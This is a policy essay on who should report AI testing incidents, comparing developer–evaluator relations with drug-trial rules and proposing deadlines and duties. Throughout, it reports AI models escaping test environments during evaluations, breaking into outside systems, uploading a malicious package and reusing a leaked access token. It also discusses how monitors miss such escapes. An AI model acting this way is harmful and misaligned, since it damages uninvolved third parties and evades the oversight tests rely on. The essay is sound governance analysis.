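Publication terms for AI evaluations vary, even between the same two organisations. When METR assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026, it wrote the first draft of the summary, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final text (METR, 2026). METR disclosed this arrangement, but readers of the summary can't see what Anthropic changed.

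Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's two November reports, but METR could say whether its findings depended on the redacted material. Anthropic said it redacted the report on AI research to remove information that could help other developers move faster.

*Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reported that Anthropic cannot veto METR's conclusions. That freedom has had some effect. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

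Freedom to state a conclusion is less useful after a testing incident than in a risk assessment, where most readers want the conclusion. After a break-in, the useful facts are details such as the date, the route the model took and the name of the package it uploaded. A developer with a right to redact any non-public information could remove all of these and leave a sentence saying that the harm was limited.

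*Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter from the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of evaluators, calls for evaluators to have full editorial control and for developers to limit their non-disclosure agreements. Developers could redact only to protect critical interests in intellectual property, customers' data, privacy, security and public safety. The non-profit Transluce, a member of the forum, founded and chairs it, according to Transluce's *Governance*.

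These conditions would be an improvement, but "intellectual property" might still cover much of what Anthropic removed in November. The letter also calls for a "time-limited redaction process", which seems to limit how long a developer can spend redacting a report, not how long the redactions last.

Some secrecy is in the public interest. According to UK AISI, a paper by its Canadian counterpart argues for openness about an evaluation's purpose and methods, but for withholding dangerous biological or cyber datasets and details of how to defeat safeguards. But Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, warns against relying on opaque judgement, arguing that researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to undermine human control. If experts can't yet agree on how to interpret the evidence, an evaluator's verdict is a poor substitute for seeing it.

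None of these documents settles who announces an incident. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) suggests that evaluators working inside a developer could report incidents, but acknowledges that no standards yet exist for how they should report their findings.

### AEF-1 and its critic

An evaluator that is free to publish may still prefer not to if it depends on the developer for money, jobs or future work. The Forum tried to deal with this in AEF-1, a standard it published in December 2025. The company whose system is under test must not control the evaluator, and the evaluator must disclose potential conflicts of interest.

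The researcher Joe Bak-Coleman considers the standard far too weak. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026), he points out that its checklist covers staff who work for the developer during the evaluation, but not those who have just left or have a job offer. The journal PNAS, by contrast, counts competing interests from the previous 48 months. His best example is METR's November assessment of Anthropic. One evaluator was discussing a job with Anthropic, but the answer to the checklist's question on simultaneous employment was still "No".

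Bak-Coleman also objects that a developer's competitor could control an evaluator. Goodfire became an assessor for OpenAI in November 2026, although Anthropic had invested in Goodfire the year before. He accepts that AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose any stake Anthropic still holds, and that it is unclear from the public announcements whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire.

*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) traces how wealthy investors in AI companies also fund charities that support evaluators, while staff move between the companies, charities and evaluators. Bak-Coleman asks whether the public would trust a similar arrangement in the oil or tobacco industry.

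This is evidence of ties, not of a suppressed finding. METR itself had disclosed the job talks, and it published its disagreement with Anthropic in the same week. But Bak-Coleman's point about future access is hard to answer, because a developer may not invite back an evaluator that embarrasses it, and disclosure forms can't remove that worry.

After his first post, people involved in the Forum's work referred him to AEF-1, the closest thing to a reply so far. The second post came out on 3 December, and the Forum does not appear to have answered it in the two days since.

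The open letter goes further than AEF-1 in some respects. It would exclude evaluators that have other significant business with frontier AI companies, and it calls for funding that continues after an unflattering report. Anthropic announced its partnership with Accenture on the day the letter came out. Accenture helps businesses deploy AI, so it might have trouble meeting the first condition.

### Whether whistleblower laws protect an evaluator's staff

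Suppose an engineer at an evaluator discovers a break-in, and both the evaluator and the developer decide to keep quiet. California's SB 53 would not stop the evaluator from dismissing her for reporting it, because the law restrains only frontier developers. This is true even though her job seems to fit the law's definition of a protected "covered employee", which is an employee responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents.

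She might have a better argument against the developer, which is barred from enforcing a contract that prevents a covered employee from going to the authorities. The definition of "covered employee" does not specify the employer. A court would probably still limit it to the developer's own staff, because SB 1047, an earlier California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, expressly included contractors and SB 53 does not.

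Even if the law covered her, it would protect only reports of a violation of SB 53 or of a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk. The Irregular break-ins would probably not qualify. The law also protects only reports made to the authorities or to certain people inside the company, not to the press or the victim.

California's general whistleblower law fills part of the gap. It applies to nearly all employers in the state, including evaluators. It protects employees who report a suspected violation of law to a public body, but is of little help if the incident broke no law.

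The EU's Whistleblower Directive goes further. It has applied to breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, and it expressly covers people who work under the supervision of contractors and subcontractors. It also protects the organisation a whistleblower works for, so a developer could not lawfully retaliate by cancelling an evaluator's contract. A confidentiality agreement does not override these rights.

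A whistleblower in the EU can go public, but usually only if the authorities have failed to act or the public interest is in imminent or obvious danger. The main limitation is that she must have reasonable grounds to believe that someone has broken a rule. She might also find these rights hard to use if she works in California or Israel for a firm with no European office.

Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* describes a workshop where experts called for legal protection for outside evaluators. A small firm may need protection from lawsuits as much as its staff need job security.

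### When delay is justified

There are good reasons not to publish everything at once. If a model broke in through a flaw the victim has not yet fixed, an announcement could lead to a second attack. Other people might copy the model's method. An early account may also be wrong, as Anthropic's was about what Claude had believed.

Each of these reasons justifies withholding particular information for a particular time.

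| Reason for delay | What it justifies withholding | When it expires |
|---|---|---|
| The victim is still vulnerable | The flaw, and anything that identifies the victim's system | When the victim has repaired it, or at a fixed limit |
| Others could copy the method | Working code, prompts and ways round safeguards | When the method stops working, which may take years |
| The inquiry is unfinished | Conclusions about cause and blame | On a date set in advance |
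| The police ask for silence | Details that could alert a suspect | When the police withdraw the request |
| The victim wants privacy | The victim's name | When the victim agrees |
| The details are commercially valuable | The trade secret itself | When competitors know it or it is out of date |

A company that delays disclosure until its inquiry is finished needs a deadline, because it can always find something else to investigate. Regulators solve the same problem with drug sponsors by requiring a short first report and a fuller one later. Google explained its seven weeks of silence by saying that its incidents did not warrant disclosure, which would be a reason never to disclose them rather than a reason for delay.

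Security researchers already use fixed time limits for disclosing flaws. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for software flaws, normally gives the maker 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing the details, or seven days if attackers are already exploiting it. In 2025 the team also began announcing, within about a week of telling the maker, that it had found a flaw in a named product. This early notice omits the technical details, so it gives attackers little help.

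Suppose a model under test breaks into a clinic's computer system through an unknown flaw in the booking software. The clinic and the software's maker need to know immediately so that the flaw can be repaired. Within days, the developer could announce that a model had broken into a health provider's system during a test, without naming the clinic or the software. It could publish the technical details after the maker has repaired the flaw and other clinics have had time to install the update.

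A police request is the only reason in the table that justifies keeping the news from the victim. The case for delay is also weaker when the developer can't identify everyone affected. If Anthropic couldn't trace the owners of some systems that had installed the PyPI package, publishing the package's name was the only way to reach them. PyPI had already removed the package by then, so naming it would have carried little risk.

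Delay also harms other professionals. On 31 August 2026 METR disclosed two attacks on its own systems. In March someone stole a key that gave access to public AI models and ran up a large bill, and in May attackers probed its servers and tried to reach internal data. METR investigated with its security consultants and believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive. It deserves credit for publishing incidents it could have kept to itself. But other evaluators hold similar secrets, and a warning in May would have been more useful to them than a thorough account three months later.

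## How far the comparison with drug trials holds

Drug regulation is a useful model for AI testing only if the two fields are alike in the ways that make the drug rules work. The argument for borrowing those rules runs as follows:

1. An AI developer stands to an evaluator roughly as a drug sponsor stands to a CRO.
2. In both fields, the companies have similar reasons to keep quiet when a test goes wrong.
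3. Reporting rules make that silence less common in drug trials.
4. Similar rules would therefore make it less common in AI testing.

The conclusion also depends on the unstated assumption that the drug rules would work for AI testing. They might work for drugs only because of something AI testing lacks, such as a regulator that can keep a product off the market. If so, lawmakers could copy the rules and gain little.

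### Whether an evaluator resembles a CRO

Irregular fits the comparison well. It ran test environments for its clients, much as PPD monitored trial sites for Aventis, and both firms were well placed to notice faults in the work they handled.

A CRO helps a sponsor produce evidence about a drug, and the FDA then judges that evidence, but some AI evaluators judge the evidence themselves. When METR reviewed Anthropic's risk report, it assessed whether the company's conclusions were sound, which is closer to auditing a company's accounts than to a CRO's work. *FLARE-AI* (2026), a paper on reporting flaws in AI systems, separates in-house testing from contracted ("second-party") testing and independent ("third-party") testing. A CRO's work is second-party, while METR aims to be a third party.

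Third-party auditing of frontier AI is fairly new. *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, an early statement from METR's staff, described METR's work on GPT-4 and Claude as informal pilots or research collaborations. METR worked under non-disclosure agreements and had no right or responsibility to tell anyone outside the companies what it found. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), AVERI's founding framework, *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), argues that credible audits need deep, secure access to non-public information. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) reports that most third-party evaluations have not included access to developers' live internal systems. A CRO's monitor, by contrast, can usually compare a site's reports with the original patient records.

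A duty to tell the client suits a contractor that runs tests, but it is too weak for an auditor, because the client is the company being audited. An auditor is more like the ethics committee than the CRO. Copernicus, the ethics committee for the Ketek trial, ran no part of the study but had to report any serious non-compliance to the FDA, which it failed to do.

The same organisation can both audit a developer and run tests of its own. If one of METR's tests damaged a third party's server during an assessment of a developer, METR would have its own incident to report. Its reporting duties should therefore depend on what it did in that test, not on whether it calls itself an auditor.

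No developer hired the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, to run its July tests. The institute designed them itself, which would make it the sponsor in a drug trial. OpenAI and Anthropic were more like drug companies that supply a medicine for someone else's trial.

### Whether the same reasons for silence arise

Evaluators that developers pay face similar financial pressure. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) point out in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* that evaluators have a reason to be lenient when developers can shop around. They compare this with the period before the 2008 financial crisis, when a bank that could not get a top rating for its securities from one credit-rating agency went to another.

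The comparison with rating agencies fits testing incidents less closely. Agencies won business by giving clients the ratings they wanted, whereas an evaluator that hides a break-in may mainly be protecting itself. But its client may also want the break-in kept quiet, and then neither company has a commercial reason to report it.

Refusing payment removes only part of the pressure on an evaluator. METR takes no money from AI companies, though it uses large amounts of free model access. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* acknowledges that METR depends on good relationships with the companies and that this affected how it ran the exercise. METR let companies withdraw silently, was slow to contest redactions, and sometimes left out an unflattering claim. It deserves credit for admitting this, but less candid evaluators may face the same pressure.

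Dependence on access is probably a bigger problem for evaluators than for CROs. A CRO that loses a sponsor can seek work from many others, but only a handful of companies build the most capable models. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* mapped 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards and found that 68% were internal. Outsiders did the other 166 or so, and the same organisations appear in different developers' cards. Evaluators have some bargaining power because qualified ones are scarce, but a developer can still do more of the work itself.

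Developers also differ from sponsors in what they stand to lose. A sponsor that reports bad data may lose a drug's approval, while an AI developer mostly risks lawsuits, embarrassment and lost customers. Google said nothing publicly for seven weeks, which shows that a company may stay silent even when it has no approval to lose.

This premise is therefore the best supported of the three, though the evidence is mostly about incentives. Irregular did tell its clients about the fault, and METR published the attacks on its own systems.

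The drug rules do little about these incentives, because sponsors still choose and pay their CROs. Kalkar and colleagues draw instead on the example of the fees that drug companies have paid towards the FDA's reviews since 1992. They propose that AI companies pay compulsory fees into a common fund, and that an independent administrator choose and pay the evaluators. An evaluator's pay could not depend on a favourable result.

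The FDA's reliance on industry fees is also a warning. According to AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024), fees paid for 65% of the agency's work by one estimate, and the FDA negotiates with the industry over how to use them. The institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, thinks this gives drug companies leverage over their regulator. Kalkar and colleagues would bar both companies and evaluators from governing the fund. That could end the competition for repeat business, but evaluators would still depend on developers for access unless the law guaranteed it.

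### Whether the drug rules reduce silence

None of the drug cases in the earlier sections compares the same companies with and without a reporting rule. Ketek is weak evidence against such rules, because Aventis had no clear duty to report its suspicions. Sponsors post most of the trial results US law requires, even without fines, and this is the closest thing to a measurement of a reporting rule's effect. However, those sponsors often need the FDA's approval for their next drug, so they have other reasons to comply.

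The AI Now Institute considers the FDA's power to come from its control over market entry, and finds that the agency is much less able to act once a drug is on sale. It also argues that if fines are the only penalty, a rich technology company can treat them as a routine expense.

The threat of refusal can also encourage companies to hide problems. Aventis needed Study 3014 to win approval for Ketek, which gave it a motive to defend the data. The power to refuse approval gives a company more to lose from reporting a problem as well as from being caught hiding one. This power helps most when the regulator can find problems by itself, as the FDA did when a routine inspection exposed the fraud at Kirkman-Campbell's site.

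AI developers mostly face neither approval nor routine inspection. The EU is a partial exception, because the European Commission can demand documents, evaluate a general-purpose model itself and, if necessary, order its withdrawal. The United States may have some kind of approval process. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) describes a secret government framework for deciding which models developers can release. The group Protect Democracy received 132 pages of government records after suing for them, but Marcus says almost nobody knows what the framework contains. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether hiding a testing incident would count against a developer.

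The best evidence of what happens without such powers comes from the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (2026), by Stephen Casper and three colleagues. They collected 449 evaluation reports published by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations between March 2023 and August 2026. The reports contained 1,120 findings about frontier models, of which 211 were adverse findings about a possible safety hazard in an identifiable model or developer.

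Casper and colleagues looked for company responses to the 179 findings that met their criteria for significant risk. They counted only specific and proportionate measures, such as a new safeguard or a change to the model, that the company had publicly attributed to the finding. They found no such response for 154 of the findings (86%). They documented some effect on government policy for 40 of the 211 adverse findings, but only one case involved binding action.

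The 86% figure may overstate the share of warnings that companies ignored, because a developer that fixed a problem quietly, or announced a fix without crediting the evaluator, would count as not having responded. The study covers findings about models, not accidents during tests, and it does not show that drug companies respond more often. Its comparison with drugs and other industries is about how their oversight bodies hold companies accountable.

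Still, the result is a reason to doubt that filing a report is enough. In most of these cases the evaluator had already made the problem public, and the public could see no change. A drug sponsor that receives a poor inspection report has to respond to it. Without an equivalent power to demand answers, an AI reporting rule would improve record-keeping but might not change behaviour much.

Lawmakers could put some pressure on evaluators instead. The FDA can bar people and companies from regulated work, for example if an investigator falsifies records. California's SB 813, passed in September 2026, lets evaluators apply for an official designation, and Kalkar and colleagues argue that authorities should be able to revoke such designations for poor work. But SB 813 does not require any developer to hire a designated evaluator, so losing the designation may not hurt an evaluator much. Losing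 official status would matter more under the proposed federal FRONTIER Act, which would require large developers to be assessed by licensed evaluators every six months.

### Consent, spread and speed

Some differences between drug trials and AI tests would matter even if AI had a strong regulator. Unlike trial participants, outsiders affected by an AI test haven't agreed to the risk, so consent can't justify it. Someone also has to find them before warning them.

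People harmed by an AI safety test may be harder to find than people harmed by a drug trial. A drug acts almost entirely on the people who take it, so the sponsor generally knows who is at risk, although some live vaccines can spread to a patient's family. A model that reaches the internet can affect any connected system. The harm may also continue after the test stops, since stolen passwords still work and a malicious package can remain on a stranger's computer.

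AI tests also run much faster than drug trials. Suppose a testing firm runs 2,000 tests a day in an environment with a fault that causes a break-in once in 10,000 tests. If testing continues for the seven days that a drug sponsor has to report a fatal reaction, the chance of at least one more break-in is about 75% (1 − 0.9999¹⁴⁰⁰⁰). If it continues for one day, the chance is about 18%. Stopping the tests matters more here than reporting the break-in, and even the five working days that US rules give a sponsor to stop a dangerous trial would be far too long.

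Anthropic could replay its model from partway through a transcript to investigate what caused its behaviour, whereas a doctor cannot repeat a patient's stroke to find the cause. AI companies should therefore often be able to follow a short first report with a useful account of the cause sooner than drug companies can.

The reporting exemption for expected drug reactions would be a bad rule for break-ins by AI models. A developer could write in its system card that a model may attack real websites during tests, but that warning would not reduce the harm to the owner of the next website it attacked.

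### The debate over an "FDA for AI"

Most people who recommend drug regulation as a model for AI mean approval before release, not incident reporting. According to 凤凰网's *“AI教父”辛顿提议AI行业建立FDA式审批机制* (2026), the Nobel-winning AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said in October 2026 that AI companies should have to convince a regulator that a product is safe before they release it, as drug companies do at a cost of around a billion dollars. *Certified Safe* (2024) also argues for approval regulation, but recommends that governments put several other measures in place first.

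The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023), by Merlin Stein and Connor Dunlop, looks for lessons in the FDA's oversight of medicine and medical devices. According to Digital Watch's *Ada Lovelace institute publishes new report on applying FDA oversight Lessons*, the report proposes applying the principles for high-risk devices to foundation models, the general-purpose models on which other products are built.

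The AI Now Institute is more sceptical about that step. It thinks FDA-style checks work best for specific applications, because a regulator can ask whether a product for reading X-rays does so safely and effectively. Nobody can list in advance all the harms a general-purpose model might cause. The institute takes no position on whether AI needs a new agency, but it admires how the FDA made a secretive industry produce evidence, and it sees the agency's database of adverse incidents as a useful example for AI. A database like this would be useful even if regulators did not have to approve general-purpose models.

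Critics focus on delay. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* argues that the FDA is too cautious because people blame it when it approves a harmful drug but not when patients die waiting for a good one. A typical drug takes 10 to 15 years to develop and register, while an AI model may last only 10 to 15 months. Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson, whom the AI Now Institute quotes, expect licensing to lead to technological stagnation.

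This is a serious objection to copying the approval process, but it barely applies to incident reporting, because a developer can send a short report about a break-in without delaying a release. The Belfer study raises the harder question of whether companies will act on reports if nobody can stop them from selling the product.

Approval for sale may also come too late. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, says in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) that "external deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm". The break-ins of 2026 support his view, since they happened during tests and a check before release would not have prevented them. For testing incidents, the more relevant precedent is an earlier checkpoint in drug regulation that advocates of an FDA for AI tend to overlook. An American sponsor must send the FDA its plans and generally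 wait 30 days before giving a new drug to the first participant.

### Which features of drug regulation would work for AI testing

| Feature of drug regulation | Does it transfer? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A contractor must tell its client about serious incidents | Yes, for contractors that run tests | Either company may be the only one to notice a fault |
| A short first report comes before the cause is known | Yes | Affected people need the facts before the explanation |
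| A report is not an admission of fault | Yes | AI companies also fear lawsuits |
| Serious breaches are reportable even if nobody is hurt | Yes | Near misses and invalid results can matter as much as harm |
| The sponsor carries the main duty | With changes | A government institute may run a test that no developer commissioned |
| An ethics committee reports directly to the regulator | With changes | It suits evaluators that judge developers, but AI often has no clear recipient |
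| Deadlines of 7 or 15 days | With changes | Thousands of tests can run in that time |
| Investigators warn participants | With changes | Someone must first identify the affected outsiders |
| The regulator reviews plans before testing starts | With changes | A 30-day wait may be too long for tests that take hours |
| Expected reactions need no urgent report | No | Predicting a break-in does not make it harmless |
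| Participants consent to the risk | No | Affected outsiders do not know about the test |
| The regulator can refuse approval | Mostly not at present | Few developers need public permission to release a model |

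## A division of reporting duties between developers and evaluators

Many of the drug rules could work in AI testing, but a contract or law would have to specify which company each rule binds. Companies, researchers and governments have made several proposals since 2025, most of which put the duty to report on the developer and leave the evaluator's role vague.

### What others have proposed

On 4 August 2026, after the incidents at Irregular and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), OpenAI promised to review its outside testing "in the coming weeks". The review would cover when to allow internet access, when a test must stop, and how to report and escalate incidents. OpenAI did not say how quickly evaluators would have to report incidents to it, and it is unclear whether the new processes are in force.

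Irregular promised a white paper on running cyber evaluations safely, but does not appear to have published it by early December. In its August post, Irregular asked for better coordination between organisations and a pre-agreed framework for sharing evidence such as transcripts. It also planned to document each test's set-up and assumptions with the client, a step that might have prevented the misunderstanding about internet access. A critic quoted by The Record, a cybersecurity news site, complained that the post contained no dates, no named people responsible for the repairs and no criteria for checking them. A white paper with the same gaps would be hard to turn into contract terms.

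The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, published guidance on outside assessments in August 2025. The Forum asks evaluators to handle data securely, control access to it and follow confidentiality agreements, but does not require them to notify anyone of an incident. In slides for a government workshop, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), the Forum distinguishes the continuous sharing of safety information from a formal report to a government body. Irregular's warning to OpenAI in July was information sharing and did not inform any government body.

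The US government has since addressed evaluators directly. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), from three federal agencies concerned with standards, intelligence and cybersecurity, is for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable AI agents. Three of its ten practices are to coordinate with affected parties, notify the government and share information publicly. The agencies also want organisations to create a channel through which outsiders can report incidents to them. All of this is voluntary. When a developer and an evaluator share a test, each could also reasonably expect the other to make the report. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a bulletin from November, lists the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users as something still to clarify, and does not mention evaluators. ("SI" stands for super intelligence,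 the US government's current term for AI.)

*General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, a 2025 paper by Longpre and colleagues, proposed a more detailed system for reporting flaws in AI models. An evaluator would fill in a standard form with the system's name, the time, a description of the flaw and instructions for reproducing it. A new Disclosure Coordination Center would pass the form to every developer whose models might share the flaw, and eventually to the public. Developers would promise not to sue researchers who had followed the rules. The form exists, but somebody would have to set up and run the centre. The system was also meant for flaws in models, whereas Irregular's flaw was in the test environment. Still, Irregular's clients lacked a body like the centre that knows who else might be affected.

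Arnold and Llerena propose laws requiring developers to report events likely to change the government's or the public's understanding of AI risks, such as an unexpected security failure, even if nobody was hurt. Agencies could write detailed rules and investigate. A company busy with an urgent repair could send a simple notice first and a full report later. They propose no reporting duty for evaluators, though they think outside auditors would be well placed to gather the facts after an incident.

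An earlier proposal from Apollo Research, *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025), would require developers to write a "national security case" for each system. Any event that weakens a claim in the case would be an incident, and developers would have 24 hours to report it to a government agency. This definition covers invalid test results better than most, because a broken test weakens any claim that relied on it.

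Anthropic's framework of June 2026 would require developers to engage external evaluators and disclose incidents on an ongoing basis (Anthropic, 2026). *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November by its chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), outlines legislation that would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the companies and let the government block risky training. This would give evaluators access and work, but the duty to disclose incidents would still fall on developers. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* reports that the outline has had a cool reception outside Anthropic (Terry, 2026).

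### Nine rules for sharing the work

The nine rules below are an original proposal, based on the drug rules and failures described earlier. No company or regulator has adopted them as a set. They apply to every kind of testing incident, including leaks and invalid results.

| Rule | Drug rule or failure behind it | Contract or law |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The developer keeps every reporting duty that the contract does not assign | US sponsors keep any obligation they do not transfer in writing | Contract, with law to settle who answers to the authority |
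| 2. Whoever learns of an incident stops the affected tests and tells the other party within 24 hours | EU investigators have 24 hours to tell the sponsor | Contract |
| 3. A first report is due 72 hours after either party becomes aware | A CRO's delay usually does not count towards the sponsor's deadline | Law |
| 4. The evaluator reports directly if the developer does not confirm that it has filed | PPD told Aventis about the Ketek data, but neither told the FDA | Law |
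| 5. A testing firm reports a shared fault to all exposed clients and to one authority | IBT's clients learned of its fraud at different times | Contract for the clients, law for the authority |
| 6. Whoever can identify an affected outsider tells them first | Investigators warn participants because sponsors know them only by a code | Law |
| 7. No contract may bar a report to the authority or an affected outsider | Confidentiality may have limited what PPD could tell the FDA | Law |
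| 8. Both parties keep their logs for two years | Key-card data exposed false records at Cetero | Contract |
| 9. The finder of an invalid result tells the other party, and the developer corrects what it published | Aventis submitted data that its CRO had questioned | Contract for the notice, law for the correction |

Under the first rule, a developer can pay its evaluator to write and send the reports, but the developer is still responsible to the authority if no report arrives. This is closer to the European drug rule than to the American one.

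The 72-hour deadline matches the one in New York and Illinois law, so developers would not need a separate process for it. A party counts as aware once any of its staff has reasonable grounds to suspect an incident. Those grounds can come from an outsider's warning, but not from a transcript that nobody has read.

For drug trials, the fairest arrangement seemed to be a 24-hour deadline for the contractor, followed by a fresh deadline for the sponsor. AI tests need a stricter version, because thousands more tests can run during a delay and either party may be the first to know. If the evaluator notifies the developer within 24 hours, the developer still has 48 hours to file. If the notice is late, the developer should get 48 hours from receiving it. For example, if an evaluator discovers a break-in at nine on Monday morning but doesn't tell the developer until nine on Thursday morning, when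 the report is already due, the developer has until nine on Saturday morning to file. The evaluator is responsible for the two-day delay.

The first report should be short and can leave the cause for a later report. It would identify the model and cover what it reached, whether the tests have stopped, who has been told, and when each party became aware of the incident, so that the authority could see where any delay arose.

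The developer would send the evaluator the authority's receipt as proof of filing. If no receipt arrives by the deadline, the evaluator would have another 24 hours to file its own report. It would not have to decide whether the developer is hiding something, a judgement a contractor would be reluctant to make about a client. If the developer argues that the event is not reportable and the evaluator disagrees, the evaluator should file anyway and attach the developer's reasons, much as a European sponsor must pass on an investigator's view of the cause alongside its own.

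A testing firm that finds a shared fault would have 24 hours to warn every client that used the faulty environment, including those with no known incident. Within 72 hours it would give the authority a confidential list of those clients. The authority would publish the number of exposed clients within a week, without naming them, and track the incidents under one reference.

A single authority may also be able to reconstruct events that no developer could. OpenAI says that during AISI's July tests, its model reused a GitHub access token that another developer's agent had left in public. Neither developer's transcripts would be likely to show everything that happened. A private coordination centre like the one Longpre and Appel propose could pass warnings between companies, but it would have no power to demand a client list.

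Whichever party identifies an affected outsider should notify them within 24 hours. The developer may recognise a company from a model's transcript, while the evaluator may find its address in the network records. Neither should wait for a joint statement or the authority's permission, unless the police ask for a delay. The notice should state when the intrusion happened, which systems and passwords were involved, and whom to contact. If nobody can trace a system's owner, the developer should publish enough detail for the owner to recognise the problem, such as the name of a malicious package.

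The two parties' logs are most useful when separate, because investigators can then compare the developer's transcripts with the evaluator's network records. Both parties should search their logs whenever the authority warns of a similar fault elsewhere. The two-year period is a matter of judgement. One year would have been enough for the January incident that Anthropic found in August, but some discoveries will take longer.

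Invalid results need longer deadlines, because confirming that a result is invalid usually requires repeating the test. The developer could have seven days to mark a published result as doubtful, which is the EU's limit for reporting serious breaches of trial rules. It could then have 45 days to correct or withdraw the result, the period the FDA once proposed for reporting falsified data. If the developer does neither, the evaluator should be free to publish a correction.

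### What a contract can do

Developers and evaluators could adopt much of this without waiting for lawmakers. The 24-hour notice, the log-keeping and the default division of duties would fit in an ordinary testing contract, and OpenAI could include them in its promised notification process. Each client also has a reason to want its testing firm to warn every other client, since that client may need the next warning itself.

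But only the parties to a contract can normally enforce it. If the developer and the evaluator both want to keep an incident quiet, neither will sue the other for breaking a promise to report it. A hacked company is not a party and may not know about the promise. A contract also can't oblige a public authority to accept a report or act on it. The rules on direct reporting, affected outsiders and confidentiality therefore need to be set out in law. The same law should state, as the US drug rules do, that a report is not an admission of fault.

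### Unpaid and government evaluators

Evaluators that work without pay, such as METR, usually still sign an agreement to get access to a model, and that agreement can include the same terms. METR would have the evaluator's duties when it runs its own tests. When it audits a developer, its duties would resemble those of an ethics committee. If it came across an unreported incident, it would tell the developer within 24 hours and file its own report if no receipt followed.

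Non-profit evaluators may struggle to pay for two years of log storage. The developer could provide it, although this would make the evaluator more dependent on the developer. METR already accepts large amounts of free model use from developers, so storage seems a minor addition.

Independent researchers who use a public model have no agreement with the developer beyond the terms of service. A 24-hour deadline for reporting every flaw they find would be excessive, and a voluntary form like Longpre and Appel's suits them better. But if a researcher's test may have harmed an outsider, the researcher should warn both the outsider and the developer. The developer needs to publish a contact for such warnings and promise not to punish people who use it in good faith.

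A government institute that designs and runs its own test is in the position of a drug sponsor, so it should be responsible for the first report and send it to a public body outside its own department. It must also tell the developers, because they may be running the same models elsewhere. With a 24-hour limit, AISI would have notified OpenAI five days earlier.

Reports about classified tests need a recipient with the right security clearance. An affected outside party should still hear that someone has entered its systems and what it needs to repair, even if the institute can't reveal the purpose of the test.

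### The Irregular case under these rules

Anthropic had found three incidents by Friday 24 July. The table shows the latest date for each later step if the rules had applied and every party had used all the time allowed. It assumes that Anthropic could identify the three organisations immediately.

| Step | Latest date under the rules | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic tells Irregular | Saturday 25 July | Monday 27 July |
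| Anthropic contacts the three organisations | Saturday 25 July | From Monday 27 July |
| Irregular warns every exposed client | Sunday 26 July | OpenAI on 29 July, Meta and Google in late July |
| Anthropic sends a first report to the authority | Monday 27 July | No such report is public |
| Irregular sends the authority its list of clients | Tuesday 28 July | No such list is public |
| Google sends a first report to the authority | 3 August | Google confirmed its incidents publicly on 18 September |
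| The authority publishes the number of exposed clients | 4 August | The public learned of the fourth affected developer on 18 September |

The companies that moved quickly would have saved only a few days. Irregular would have heard two days sooner and OpenAI three days sooner. Earlier notice might have prevented another break-in if other developers' tests were still running that weekend. Anthropic would probably have published its 30 July account at about the same time.

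Google's case would have changed more. Google learned of its incidents at the end of July, so the authority would have had a report more than six weeks before the public found out. The rules would not have forced Google to announce them. But when a reporter asked Irregular on 7 August whether other clients were affected, the published count would have shown that at least four had been exposed, and Google might then have found it harder to stay silent.

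The due date for a first report on the fourth Anthropic incident is harder to work out, because Anthropic has not said which day in August its staff found the incident. Even if they found it on 31 August, the report would have been due on 3 September, six days before Anthropic disclosed the incident.

### The months before anyone noticed

These time savings are small compared with the months the incidents had gone undetected. A deadline that starts only when someone becomes aware of an incident could not have shortened that period.

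A reporting rule also can't cover incidents that nobody finds. Researchers at the leading AI companies think hundreds or even thousands of similar escapes may have happened over the summer, according to CyberScoop's *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (2026). METR's president, Chris Painter, told Congress in October that developers had come to rely almost entirely on other AI systems to monitor models during tests, because the tests produce too much data for people to read.

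Hacking tests are particularly hard to monitor because the model is supposed to attack things. Irregular explained that existing monitors also flag most of the legitimate attacks. The real incidents were also rare and usually came after hundreds of steps. Suppose a monitor catches 99% of break-ins and wrongly flags 1% of harmless runs. In 100,000 runs with ten break-ins, it would catch nearly all ten but raise about 1,000 false alarms. Only about one alert in 100 would be real, and a tired reviewer could easily dismiss it.

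An open connection is easier to look for than bad behaviour. NIST, NSA and CISA recommend limiting a model's network access to a list of approved addresses where possible, and sending the traffic through a monitored gateway. If a test is meant to be offline, any connection to a public website is a sign that something is wrong, whatever the model was trying to do. A tester could also try to load a public page from inside the test environment before each run. Either check would probably have exposed Irregular's fault within minutes. Both would have been less useful to AISI, which had opened the connection on purpose.

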